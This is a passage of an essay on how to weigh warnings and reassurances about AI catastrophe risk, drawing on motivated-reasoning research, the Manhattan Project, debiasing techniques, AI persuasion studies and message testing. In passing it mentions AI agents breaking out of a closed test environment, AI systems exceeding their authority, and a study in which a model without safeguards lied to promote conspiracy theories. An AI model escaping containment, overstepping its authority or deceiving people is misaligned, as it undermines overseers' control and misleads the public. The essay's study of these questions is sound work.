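Few listeners get a complete argument they can check. Some of the evidence for step 3, for example, comes from AI companies' accounts of how their systems misbehaved. Most people who heard Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% had only his word for it. A speaker with a stake in the matter can also mislead people without saying anything false, by leaving out whatever doesn't suit her.

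Likelihood ratios show how much to discount her. Suppose a listener gives some danger a probability of 5%. She thinks that people in a position to know would be alarmed 50% of the time if the danger is real and 10% of the time if it isn't. She might hear from any of three such people:

- Gail gains by warning. She warns whenever she is alarmed, and half the time when she isn't.
- Nora has nothing at stake and says what she thinks.
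- Lena would lose her job by warning. She never warns unless she is alarmed, and even then she does so only one time in five.

| Speaker | Chance she warns if the danger is real | Chance she warns if it isn't | Likelihood ratio of a warning | Listener's probability after a warning | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gail | 75% | 55% | 1.4 | 7% | 3% |
| Nora | 50% | 10% | 5 | 21% | 3% |
| Lena | 10% | 2% | 5 | 21% | 5% |

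Gail's warning hardly changes the listener's mind, while Lena's leads the listener to consider the danger about four times as likely. Lena's warning is strong evidence because she would never give it unless she was alarmed. The listener can learn almost nothing from her silence, because she would probably keep quiet either way.

Lena's sacrifice shows only that she means what she says. People have died for religions that contradict each other, so they can be sincere and still be wrong. Her sacrifice doesn't make her a better judge of the danger, so her warning counts for exactly as much as Nora's. If people in her position were just as likely to be alarmed when there was no danger, her warning would have a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it would be no evidence of danger, whatever she gave up.

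It also matters how many people could have given the warning. In a company with 1,000 employees like Lena, about 100 will speak out if the danger is real and about 20 if it isn't. The public will hear from somebody in either case, and hearing from only 20 is evidence *against* the danger. Real employees influence each other, so the count would be weaker evidence than in this example. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is good evidence that he believes what he said. A listener who wants to learn what people inside AI companies think would also have to know how many others could have spoken out in the same way and didn't.

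The same applies to reassurance. When the head of an AI company says the industry doesn't need to slow down, he is in Gail's position, since he gains if people believe him. The statement would be more informative coming from someone who had spent years raising money to prevent a catastrophe.

Often it isn't clear what a speaker stands to gain. Those who accuse AI companies of hype think that warning of extinction is good for business, because a product that could end the world sounds powerful. But such a warning may also attract regulators and lawsuits, and Swoboda and colleagues noted that tobacco and energy executives typically played risks down. Dario Amodei's call for the whole industry to pace itself might cost Anthropic a great deal, or it might help the company by holding back its rivals. Even resigning can bring fame. I know of no measurement of whether warnings of extinction make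 AI companies richer, so the charge of hype rests on a guess that they do.

### Lawsuits in the laboratory

Gail says things she doesn't believe, but a speaker whose interests are at stake may still be sincere, because those interests may have changed what the speaker believes. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews the best-known evidence for this, which comes from experiments on lawsuits.

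In these experiments, two volunteers play the plaintiff and the defendant in a case based on a real one from Texas, in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony. Each predicts what a judge awarded after reading the same material, and earns a reward for coming close. Each also says what a fair settlement would be. They then have half an hour to settle, and both pay legal fees for every five minutes they fail to agree.

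Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) report in *Creating Convergence* that plaintiffs' predictions of a judge's award were, on average, almost twice as high as defendants'. The judge had awarded $30,560. Their own experiment used 98 business students. Among the 26 pairs who got no special instructions, the plaintiff's prediction was on average $21,783 higher than the defendant's, and 35% of the pairs failed to settle. The students earned more for accurate predictions, so they weren't just bluffing.

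Because the role of plaintiff was assigned at random, the two sides should have started with similar beliefs about judges and motorcyclists. That makes these results easier to interpret than those of most research on motivated reasoning, where people who want different things usually also start with different beliefs.

In another version, from 1995, some people learned their role before reading the case, and others only after reading it and making their predictions (Autor 2006, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*). The idea was that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made. About 28% of the pairs who knew their roles first failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who learned them later.

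The true effect is probably smaller than the original experiment found. When Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, people who knew their roles first again settled less often, but by a much smaller margin. They considered the replication a success, although their Bayesian analysis favoured the hypothesis of no effect. They also found that people's tendency to weigh the legal arguments in their own favour accounted for the whole effect on settlement, which supports the original explanation.

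Experts, too, can be biased towards the side that hires them. Daniel Murrie and colleagues (2013) paid more than 100 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders' files, and let each believe that either the prosecution or the defence had hired them. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to rate the offenders as more dangerous. The difference was larger on the test that required more judgement. Forecasts of what AI will do rely almost entirely on judgement, so they may be especially prone to this bias.

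Telling people about the bias didn't help. Babcock and colleagues report that those who knew about it expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they weren't biased themselves. Asking students to list the weaknesses of their own case did help, and cut the average gap to $4,676. People who trade accusations about motives over AI may be in much the same position, and both sides could be right about each other.

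The students had held their roles for under an hour, with a few dollars or some marks at stake. Someone who has worked at an AI company for years has much more to lose, but also knows far more about AI. The experiments give a reason to adjust her estimate away from what serves her interests, but they don't show by how much, and they give no reason to ignore what she knows.

### How denial can spread through a group

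Interests may have a stronger effect when everyone in a group shares them. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, models this mathematically. In simplified form, the model works like this:

1. Several people work on a project. What each of them eventually gets depends partly on her own work and partly on everyone else's.
2. They all receive the same news about whether the project is sound.
3. If the news is bad, each can face it and stop working, or ignore it and carry on.
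4. While they wait for the outcome, those who expect it to be good enjoy their hopes, and those who expect it to be bad suffer from dread.
5. The outcome arrives, whatever they expected.

A person who ignores bad news feels hopeful for a while but wastes her effort on a bad project. Her temptation to ignore it depends on what others in the group do. If they ignore the news and their work makes things worse for her, accepting it means expecting a bigger loss. She then has more reason to ignore it too, and her continued work on the project makes the truth harder for everyone else to accept. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion".

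Suppose five engineers are building a machine. Each engineer who works on it adds 2 points to the payoff of each of the five if the machine is sound, and subtracts 2 points from each if it is unsound. An engineer who works also loses 1 point for the effort. News about the machine is good 90% of the time. Feelings count for a quarter as much as outcomes, so an engineer who expects to get 10 points enjoys 2.5 points' worth of hope.

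The news is bad. The table shows how one engineer fares.

| What the other four do | If she faces the news | If she ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Face it | 0 | −0.5 |
| Ignore it | −10 | −9 |

If the others face the news, they all stop and nobody loses anything. If she ignored it, she would gain 2.5 points from hope but lose 3 points (1 from effort and 2 from her own work), so she faces it.

If the others ignore the news, she will lose 8 points from their work whatever she does. If she accepts the news, she also loses 2 points to dread, for a total of −10. If she ignores it too, she loses 1 point to effort and 10 from everyone's work, including the 8 from the others. But she also feels hope. She knows that she tends to overlook bad news, so she allows for a 10% chance that the machine is unsound and expects to get 8 points. That expectation gives her 2 points of hope, for a total of −9, so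 she ignores the news.

The same five people with the same news could therefore all stop and lose nothing, or all carry on and end up at −9 each. In either case, no one would do better if she alone changed her mind.

Bénabou shows that both outcomes are possible, for some strength of feeling, when

(1 − *q*)(θ<sub>H</sub> − θ<sub>L</sub>) < (1 − α)(−θ<sub>L</sub>).

Here *q* is the chance of good news, θ<sub>H</sub> and θ<sub>L</sub> are what each person gets if everyone works on a sound or an unsound project, and 1 − α is the share of her outcome that depends on the others. In the example, the left side is 0.1 × 20 = 2 and the right side is 0.8 × 10 = 8, the loss that the other four can inflict on her. If feelings count for between about 19% and 30% as much as outcomes, then either everyone faces the news or everyone ignores it, and both are possible. If feelings count for less, everyone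 faces the news, and if they count for more, everyone ignores it.

Denial doesn't spread like this if one person's carrying on still helps the others when the news is bad. For example, a sales team with a mediocre product may all benefit from one member's excessive optimism. This makes the bad news less painful for her colleagues, so they find it easier to face.

Bénabou expects collective denial mostly in ventures that are usually profitable but have a small chance of disaster, especially those involving new and complex technology, and among people who can't easily leave. He also expects subordinates to adopt their leaders' attitude. A company building advanced AI fits this description well, if advanced AI could cause a disaster.

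When he wrote, nobody had formally studied motivated thinking across a whole firm, so he relied on cases such as the space shuttle accidents and the collapse of Enron, whose employees held on average 58% of their pension portfolios in its stock. Some of his best evidence comes from the American housing bubble. Managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely than property lawyers, or analysts who covered other industries, to buy a house at the peak. They apparently believed their own optimism, though people who are confident about house prices may also be more likely to take such a job.

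An outsider can't use the model to determine whether an AI company is in denial, because the model assumes that the news is bad. Engineers also keep working and feel hopeful when the news is good. Citing the model as proof that a company's engineers are deluding themselves would be Bulverism, because it would assume they are wrong without showing it.

### Why Rotblat's colleagues stayed

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb in the Second World War, because he feared that Germany would build one first. In a 1985 article quoted in *leaving manhatten project* (Miller, 2005), he wrote that he had convinced himself that the only way to stop the Germans from using such a bomb was to have one too. Towards the end of 1944 it became evident that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, and he asked to leave. Holdren writes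 in *Retrospective* that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once this was clear.

Many of his colleagues had also joined mainly because of Germany. Rotblat, in *Rotblat Account*, a longer extract from the article, gives the reasons he heard for staying:

- The most common was scientific curiosity. These scientists wanted to find out whether the calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test.
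- Others thought the bomb would save many American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. They planned to work against its further use once there was peace.
- Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers if they took a stand.

He adds that all these people were a minority. Most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it.

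Curiosity and ambition are interests, but the point about American lives is an argument, and one can dispute it without asking why anyone found it convenient. Rotblat was also relying on his memory of conversations from forty years earlier. People would probably rather admit to curiosity than to ambition, so careers may have mattered more than people told him. He also comes out of his own account well, since he is the one who left, though he says he can't guarantee that he wouldn't behave the same way again.

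Rotblat's account doesn't fit Bénabou's model very well. In the model, people who ignore bad news come to believe that their project is sound. Rotblat's colleagues knew that the German threat had gone, and some agreed that the project should stop. But they put off deciding what followed from this, which is closer to implicatory denial. So the account is better evidence that interests keep people at work than that interests change their beliefs.

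Rotblat's departure was the kind of sacrifice that outsiders ought to be able to learn from, but they couldn't at the time. Security officers produced a thick dossier accusing him of spying. He showed that it was worthless, but the chief of intelligence still insisted that he not discuss his reasons for leaving, and they agreed on a cover story that he was worried about his wife in Poland. Outsiders learn little from a resignation if the organisation can stop people from explaining why they leave, and they learn even less when nobody resigns.

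### What those who expect catastrophe have to gain

People who warn about AI have interests too, and the best-supported charge against them is that their field mostly attracts people who already accept its warnings. Suppose 1,000 students hear the argument, 100 find it convincing and 30 of those take jobs in AI safety. A survey of AI safety workers would find nearly everyone alarmed, even if the 900 unconvinced students had good reasons for doubt. Field's survey and the 2022 forecasting tournament both have this problem to some extent.

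People who think AI may kill everyone are less likely to take a job building it, so the engineers who do will be less worried about it than a random group of people with the same knowledge.

The charge that people warn of an AI catastrophe for money is mostly assertion. An organisation that exists to prevent such a catastrophe would lose its donors if they stopped believing in the danger. But many of its employees could presumably earn good salaries building AI, so the same person may have financial reasons both to sound the alarm and to keep quiet. Nobody can tell which reason is stronger without looking at that person's circumstances.

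Group loyalty could plausibly bias people on both sides. If an hour as a plaintiff can bias someone's reading of a case, years among friends who all expect disaster may well bias their judgment too, and so may years among colleagues who all laugh at the idea. This is an inference from lawsuits, not a finding about either group.

A public reputation is also hard to give up. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky would find it embarrassing to announce that everyone will probably be fine after writing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as would a sceptic who had to announce the opposite after years of mocking such books. Neither side changed its views much in the eight-week project that brought sceptics and worried people together, but honest disagreement could explain that as well as pride.

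People who think doomsayers can't admit a mistake often cite *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, but the book is less reliable than its fame suggests. It reports that members of a small American group, which the researchers studied, expected a great flood in December 1954 and sought converts more eagerly after no flood came. Thomas Kelly (2025; not the philosopher who wrote about Moore) went through Festinger's papers and argued that the group had sought converts before the date, that most members soon gave up the belief, and that the researchers had interfered with the group. Even if the book's account were accurate, it would show only how one small group behaved after its prediction failed.

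Finally, critics say that a story about the end of the world can be comforting or give life a meaning. Some people do welcome the prospect. Billet and colleagues found that Americans differ in how far they expect the end of the world to be a good thing, but their survey covered the general public and many kinds of apocalypse. People who warn about AI mostly campaign to prevent the catastrophe, which would be odd if they looked forward to it. They might get a sense of purpose from the campaign instead, but firefighters get one from fighting fires, and they are usually right that there is a fire.

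Bénabou's main model assumes that people enjoy hope, but he says in a footnote that it could be adapted to people who mind disappointment more. They would have a motive to ignore *good* news, and a group of them could settle into what he calls collective "defensive pessimism". He considers this less relevant in practice and gives no evidence that any real group behaves this way.

Statements that go against the speaker's interests are more useful than guesses about motives, and both sides have made some. Steven Pinker admitted he had underestimated language models, and AI Impacts published a poll in which its own arguments that AI is dangerous barely changed respondents' views.

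## What helps people judge such an argument on its merits?

AI Impacts found in a poll that its own arguments barely changed people's views. This doesn't show that people judged the arguments badly, because they may have been right not to be persuaded. To learn whether a technique improves people's judgement, researchers have to test it with bad arguments as well as good ones.

Suppose 60% of readers accept a sound argument and 40% accept one with a hidden flaw. Adding a vivid story raises both figures by 20 points. Giving readers a checklist slightly raises acceptance of the sound argument and halves acceptance of the flawed one.

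| | Accept the sound argument | Accept the flawed one | Average | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No technique | 60% | 40% | 50% | 1.5 |
| Vivid story | 80% | 60% | 70% | 1.3 |
| Checklist | 65% | 20% | 42.5% | 3.25 |

The story produces more agreement but makes readers slightly worse at telling the two arguments apart. The checklist makes them much better at this, but it would look like a failure in a study that measured only agreement.

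### Considering the opposite

In the 1979 experiment on capital punishment, students mostly found fault with whichever study they disliked. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tried two ways of correcting this. They asked some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, and others to consider, at each step, whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had reached the opposite result.

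Simply asking students to be fair did little, but those who considered the opposite no longer favoured the study on their own side, and their views didn't become more extreme. A second experiment, on how people test their guesses about someone's personality, had a similar result. Lord and colleagues had only 150 participants across both experiments, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But a wish to please the researchers can't easily explain it, since both groups knew they were supposed to be fair.

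People who are asked to be fair may think they already are. The students in the lawsuit experiments seemed to think so when they were told about the bias.

The technique also helps with numbers. People's estimates tend to stay close to any figure they have just heard, which psychologists call anchoring. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that even experts did this, but less so if they first listed reasons the figure might be wrong. Someone who has just heard that the risk of extinction is 20%, or 0.1%, could list such reasons before making her own estimate.

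Two or three reasons are probably enough. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker (2002) asked people to think of ways a past event could have turned out differently. Those who had to list ten became *more* convinced that the actual outcome had been predictable, apparently because they found the task hard.

Both sides in the dispute about AI could check their reasoning by imagining the opposite result. Someone who was alarmed when AI agents broke out of a closed test environment could ask what she would have concluded if they had stayed inside. If she would have said that it proved nothing, she should be less alarmed by the breakout. A sceptic who thinks the breakout proves nothing could ask whether he would have cited it as good news if the agents had stayed inside.

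People can answer this question and still trust some results more than others. A reader may honestly answer that she would have trusted the opposite result more because it fits other things she knows. She then has to say what those things are, and someone else can check them.

### Self-affirmation

Another technique tries to make bad news easier to accept. In a typical exercise, a person chooses a value that is important to her, such as friendship or humour, and spends ten minutes writing about why it matters. The theory is that this reminds her of sources of self-worth that the bad news doesn't threaten, so she has less need to reject it.

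Joshua Correll, Steven Spencer and Mark Zanna (2004) tested this by giving students both strong and weak arguments against their views. Students who had done the exercise were better at telling the strong arguments from the weak ones, which is what a technique for improving judgement should achieve. However, this was one experiment, and all the participants were students.

Later results are less encouraging. Tracy Epton and colleagues (2015) combined many experiments on health messages and found that the exercise made people only slightly more willing to accept the messages, by an average of 0.17 standard deviations. Benjamin Lyons and colleagues (2022) reported studies of political beliefs in which several separate teams used different versions of the exercise and consistently found little effect. People increasingly treat forecasts of danger from AI as a political issue, so the political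 studies are probably the better guide. The exercise takes ten minutes and is unlikely to do harm, but these results give little reason to expect much from it.

### Dialogues with a language model

Techniques like these prepare people to judge evidence, but people can also be given evidence that answers their own reasons for a belief. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and explain why they found it convincing. A language model then argued against those reasons over several rounds. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was about as large two months later.

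The result surprised many researchers, who thought people held such beliefs for reasons that had little to do with evidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tried to find out why the dialogue worked by changing one feature of it at a time. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the dialogue.

| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief |
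|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 points |
| They told people the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| They presented the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| They told the AI to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
| They told the AI to keep its answers short | 13.8 |
| They told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last change clearly made a difference. Without facts, the AI told stories and appealed to people's feelings, which had about a third of the effect. The other differences could be due to chance, but friendliness or length may still matter a little, because the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points.

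In a second experiment, a full dialogue lowered belief by 14.6 points, and a single message that answered the person's reasons lowered it by 11.8. Chatting with the AI about something unrelated lowered it by 1.4. The dialogues also don't seem to depend on people thinking that a machine is neutral. Esther Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that they worked about as well when participants believed they were talking to a human expert.

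These results count against the view that people who hold strange beliefs are mostly immune to evidence. They also suggest that someone who wants to discuss the danger from AI should first ask which step the listener doubts and why, because a speech about all four steps may not address the listener's objection.

However, Costello and his colleagues could treat a fall in belief as an improvement only because most of the conspiracy theories were false. Nobody knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and the same method can also mislead people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. The researchers told a language model to argue against the theory with some people and for it with others.

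In the first experiment, researchers used a model without its usual safeguards and allowed it to lie. The model lowered belief in a conspiracy theory by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued in favour. People rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as slightly stronger, at 4.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.8 for the arguments against. The standard version, with its safeguards, misled people about as effectively.

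Telling the model to use only accurate information helped a great deal. The model still lowered belief in the theory by 11.0 points but raised it by only 4.6, partly because it sometimes refused to argue for the theory. The remaining increase shows that people can check every fact in an argument and still be misled by the speaker's choice of facts. When the model later corrected its false claims, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start, at least in the short run.

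If a conversation with a language model changes someone's mind, that is some evidence that the model was right, but how much depends on the size of the change. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points towards the model's side when it argued against the conspiracy theory, and 7% did when it argued for it. If we treat all the theories as false, a change that large is about 2.3 times as likely when the model is right as when it is wrong. Someone who began with even odds should then be about 70% sure that the model had argued for the truth. Smaller changes are much weaker evidence, because the average effect was nearly the same whichever side the model argued.

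A reader could ask a language model for the strongest accurate case for each side of the argument about AI and see which one answers the other's points. No one has shown that this leads to better forecasts. The companies that build these models also have a stake in the answer, so she should check the important claims in other sources.

### Tests of messages about AI

Most people who test messages about AI want to know which ones win support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They showed people four messages at a time and asked them to pick the most and least compelling, then repeated this 15 times with different sets. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last, behind those about weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health.

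The result shows how people ranked the messages, but not how the messages affected them. Someone can call a message the least compelling of four and still become more worried after reading it. Conversely, people in the AI Impacts poll could find the dummy argument about music compelling without becoming much more worried. Trippenbach and colleagues partly explain existential risk's low ranking with terror management theory, which has replicated poorly.

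A randomised trial gives better evidence about what moves people to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes one that Social Change Lab, a British research group, ran in March 2026. The researchers had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act on an index. Environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

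The scores seem to be relative to the most effective message, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people acted. The group warned in its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that messages that work in an experiment may not mobilise people outside it.

Campaigners and their opponents have both treated such results as evidence about which tactics work. The forum post recommends starting with harms closer to people's everyday lives. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, which appears to discuss the same trial, presents it as good news that the message about extinction "largely failed" and warns readers to expect more messages about warfare and the environment. Neither reaction bears on whether AI could cause extinction. If environmental harm moves people seven times as much, that may only be because they find it easier to picture or believe.

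Another study shows that a story can be persuasive without evidence behind it. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports that the most compelling of several stories had an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. That story was made up, while the others came from news reports.

Researchers could adapt these trials to test judgement instead. They could give half the participants a version of the four-step argument with a planted error, such as a step that contradicts an earlier one, and see which framing helps people notice it.

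### What campaigners recommend

Campaign groups also publish advice on talking about AI, based mostly on their own experience. The Center for AI Safety's *How to Talk About AI Safety* recommends starting with shared values, avoiding jargon and exaggeration, asking what the other person thinks, and mentioning the safeguards that people are working on. Asking for the other person's view fits the research on dialogues, and mentioning safeguards fits the finding that frightening messages work better when people hear that the remedy works. But speakers mislead their listeners if they offer more reassurance than they believe is justified.

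ControlAI's *Handling Common Reactions* suggests answering people who say that AI risk sounds like science fiction by pointing out that experts have wrongly called other technologies impossible. The astronomer Simon Newcomb dismissed long-distance flight in 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks that whatever sounds like science fiction must be false. But it is weak evidence that AI is dangerous, because it leaves out the predicted technologies that never arrived. Sceptics make the same mistake when they list only the predictions of doom that failed.

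People disagree most about whether to mention extinction at all. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares, writing for himself and Yudkowsky, argues that people worried about superintelligence should say so. He says that listeners notice when a speaker hides her real concern, and that frank conversations go better. He adds that remedies for deepfakes or job losses won't stop superintelligence, and that there may be no time to introduce the subject gradually.

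Soares's evidence for the second reason is that American officials have responded well to him in private. Officials who agree to have dinner with him may be unusually open to his views, and he says he and Yudkowsky claim no expertise in politics. The British trial is better evidence about the public. Both pieces of evidence could be accurate, since a message can fail to get strangers to sign a petition and still interest a member of Congress.

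Soares has the better case, though, when the goal is to help people judge the argument. A listener can't look for the weak step in an argument the speaker hasn't stated. If the speaker talks about water use because it polls well, her listener may reply carefully and correctly, but neither of them will learn anything about the danger that worries her.

### False alarms

Speaking openly about extinction may have drawbacks. One is that people stop trusting warnings after false alarms, as in Aesop's fable about the boy who cried wolf.

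The best evidence comes from studies of weather warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared American tornadoes in areas with different rates of false alarms. They estimated that a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people where the rate was one standard deviation higher. But Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) surveyed coastal residents who had faced two hurricanes in one summer, and found that the first, which many felt had been a false alarm, had little influence on whether people left for the second. People may forgive a false alarm if the forecaster had good reason to be worried.

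A forecaster's warning can also be more useful if it gives a probability. In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), people decided whether to treat roads against ice. Telling them the probability of frost significantly improved their decisions, but slightly reducing the number of false alarms did not.

Stating a probability also makes it easier to judge the forecaster afterwards. Suppose Olga says there is a 99% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2036, Pia says 10%, and Quentin says 0.1%. If no catastrophe happens by then, people should largely stop listening to Olga, because her forecast made that outcome about 100 times less likely than Quentin's did. Pia's forecast made it only about 10% less likely than Quentin's did, so her credibility should barely fall. If newspapers had reported both Olga and Pia as saying that "AI will kill us all", the public would probably distrust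 them equally.

### Apocalyptic language and violence

Apocalyptic rhetoric may also contribute to violence. Abrams (2026) argues in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* that people who expect the end of the world become more willing to take extreme action, and that AI industry leaders encourage this when they speak of doom. In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. The suspect had earlier told podcast reporters that AI would probably end the human race. Abrams also cites the Islamic State's use of apocalyptic ideas and the Zizians, a small group that has been linked to six deaths and whose leader saw AI as a threat to humanity.

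These cases show that a few violent people have cited the danger from AI as a reason. Because Abrams chose cases in which violence occurred, they don't show how much the language contributed. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 20% of American adults, roughly 50 million people, thought it very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and almost none of them have attacked anyone. Still, if warnings reach millions, even a tiny effect on each listener could lead to an attack.

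Billet and colleagues found a link between thinking the end is near and supporting extreme action. This helps Abrams's case a little, but the finding is about people's opinions, not violence.

Abrams accepts that AI companies must be open about the risks, and wants them to rely on "facts and not fear". Facts and fear are hard to separate when a researcher believes there is a 10% chance that everyone will die. The researcher can still avoid exaggeration and say plainly that violence is wrong and wouldn't remove the danger. The risk of violence is a good reason to choose words carefully, but it doesn't make any step of the researcher's argument less likely to be true.

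### A procedure for the reader

Koçak and colleagues used language models to break podcast guests' views into chains of premises. A reader can do something similar to her own view with a pencil:

1. Write down the step you reject, in words that someone who accepts it would agree with. If you accept the whole argument, write down the step you are least sure of.
2. Write down how likely you think it is, assuming the earlier steps have come true.
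3. Write down an observation that would change that figure, with a date. Say how likely you would be to see it if the step is true, and how likely if it is false.

Suppose Rosa doubts step 3, that people will fail to make advanced AI pursue what they intend, and gives it 10%. If she accepts 80%, 70% and 40% for the other steps, she should put the whole argument at about 2%. She decides to check whether, by the end of 2028, independent testers still find that the best AI systems often do things they weren't authorised to do. She thinks there is an 80% chance that they will if step 3 is true and a 40% chance if it is false.

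| What the testers find | Rosa's probability for step 3 | Her probability for all four steps |
|---|---|---|
| She hasn't looked yet | 10% | 2.2% |
| The systems often exceed their authority | 18% | 4.1% |
| They don't | 4% | 0.8% |

Writing down both outcomes in advance makes it harder for her to explain away the one she dislikes. It also makes her consider the opposite, since she has to say what would count as good news as well as bad. Her figures meet Carlsmith's requirement because 18% and 4%, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is, average to the 10% she started with.

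Nobody has tested this exact procedure. Sceptics and worried forecasters who spent eight weeks on a more thorough version still disagreed afterwards, so Rosa shouldn't expect it to make her agree with anyone else. She may also find that no observation would change her figure. For step 4, the permanent loss of human control, this may be because the decisive evidence would arrive too late to be useful. She could look instead at smaller failures and whether people managed to reverse them. If she also can't think of anything that would change her mind about step 1, a lack of possible evidence probably isn't the reason.
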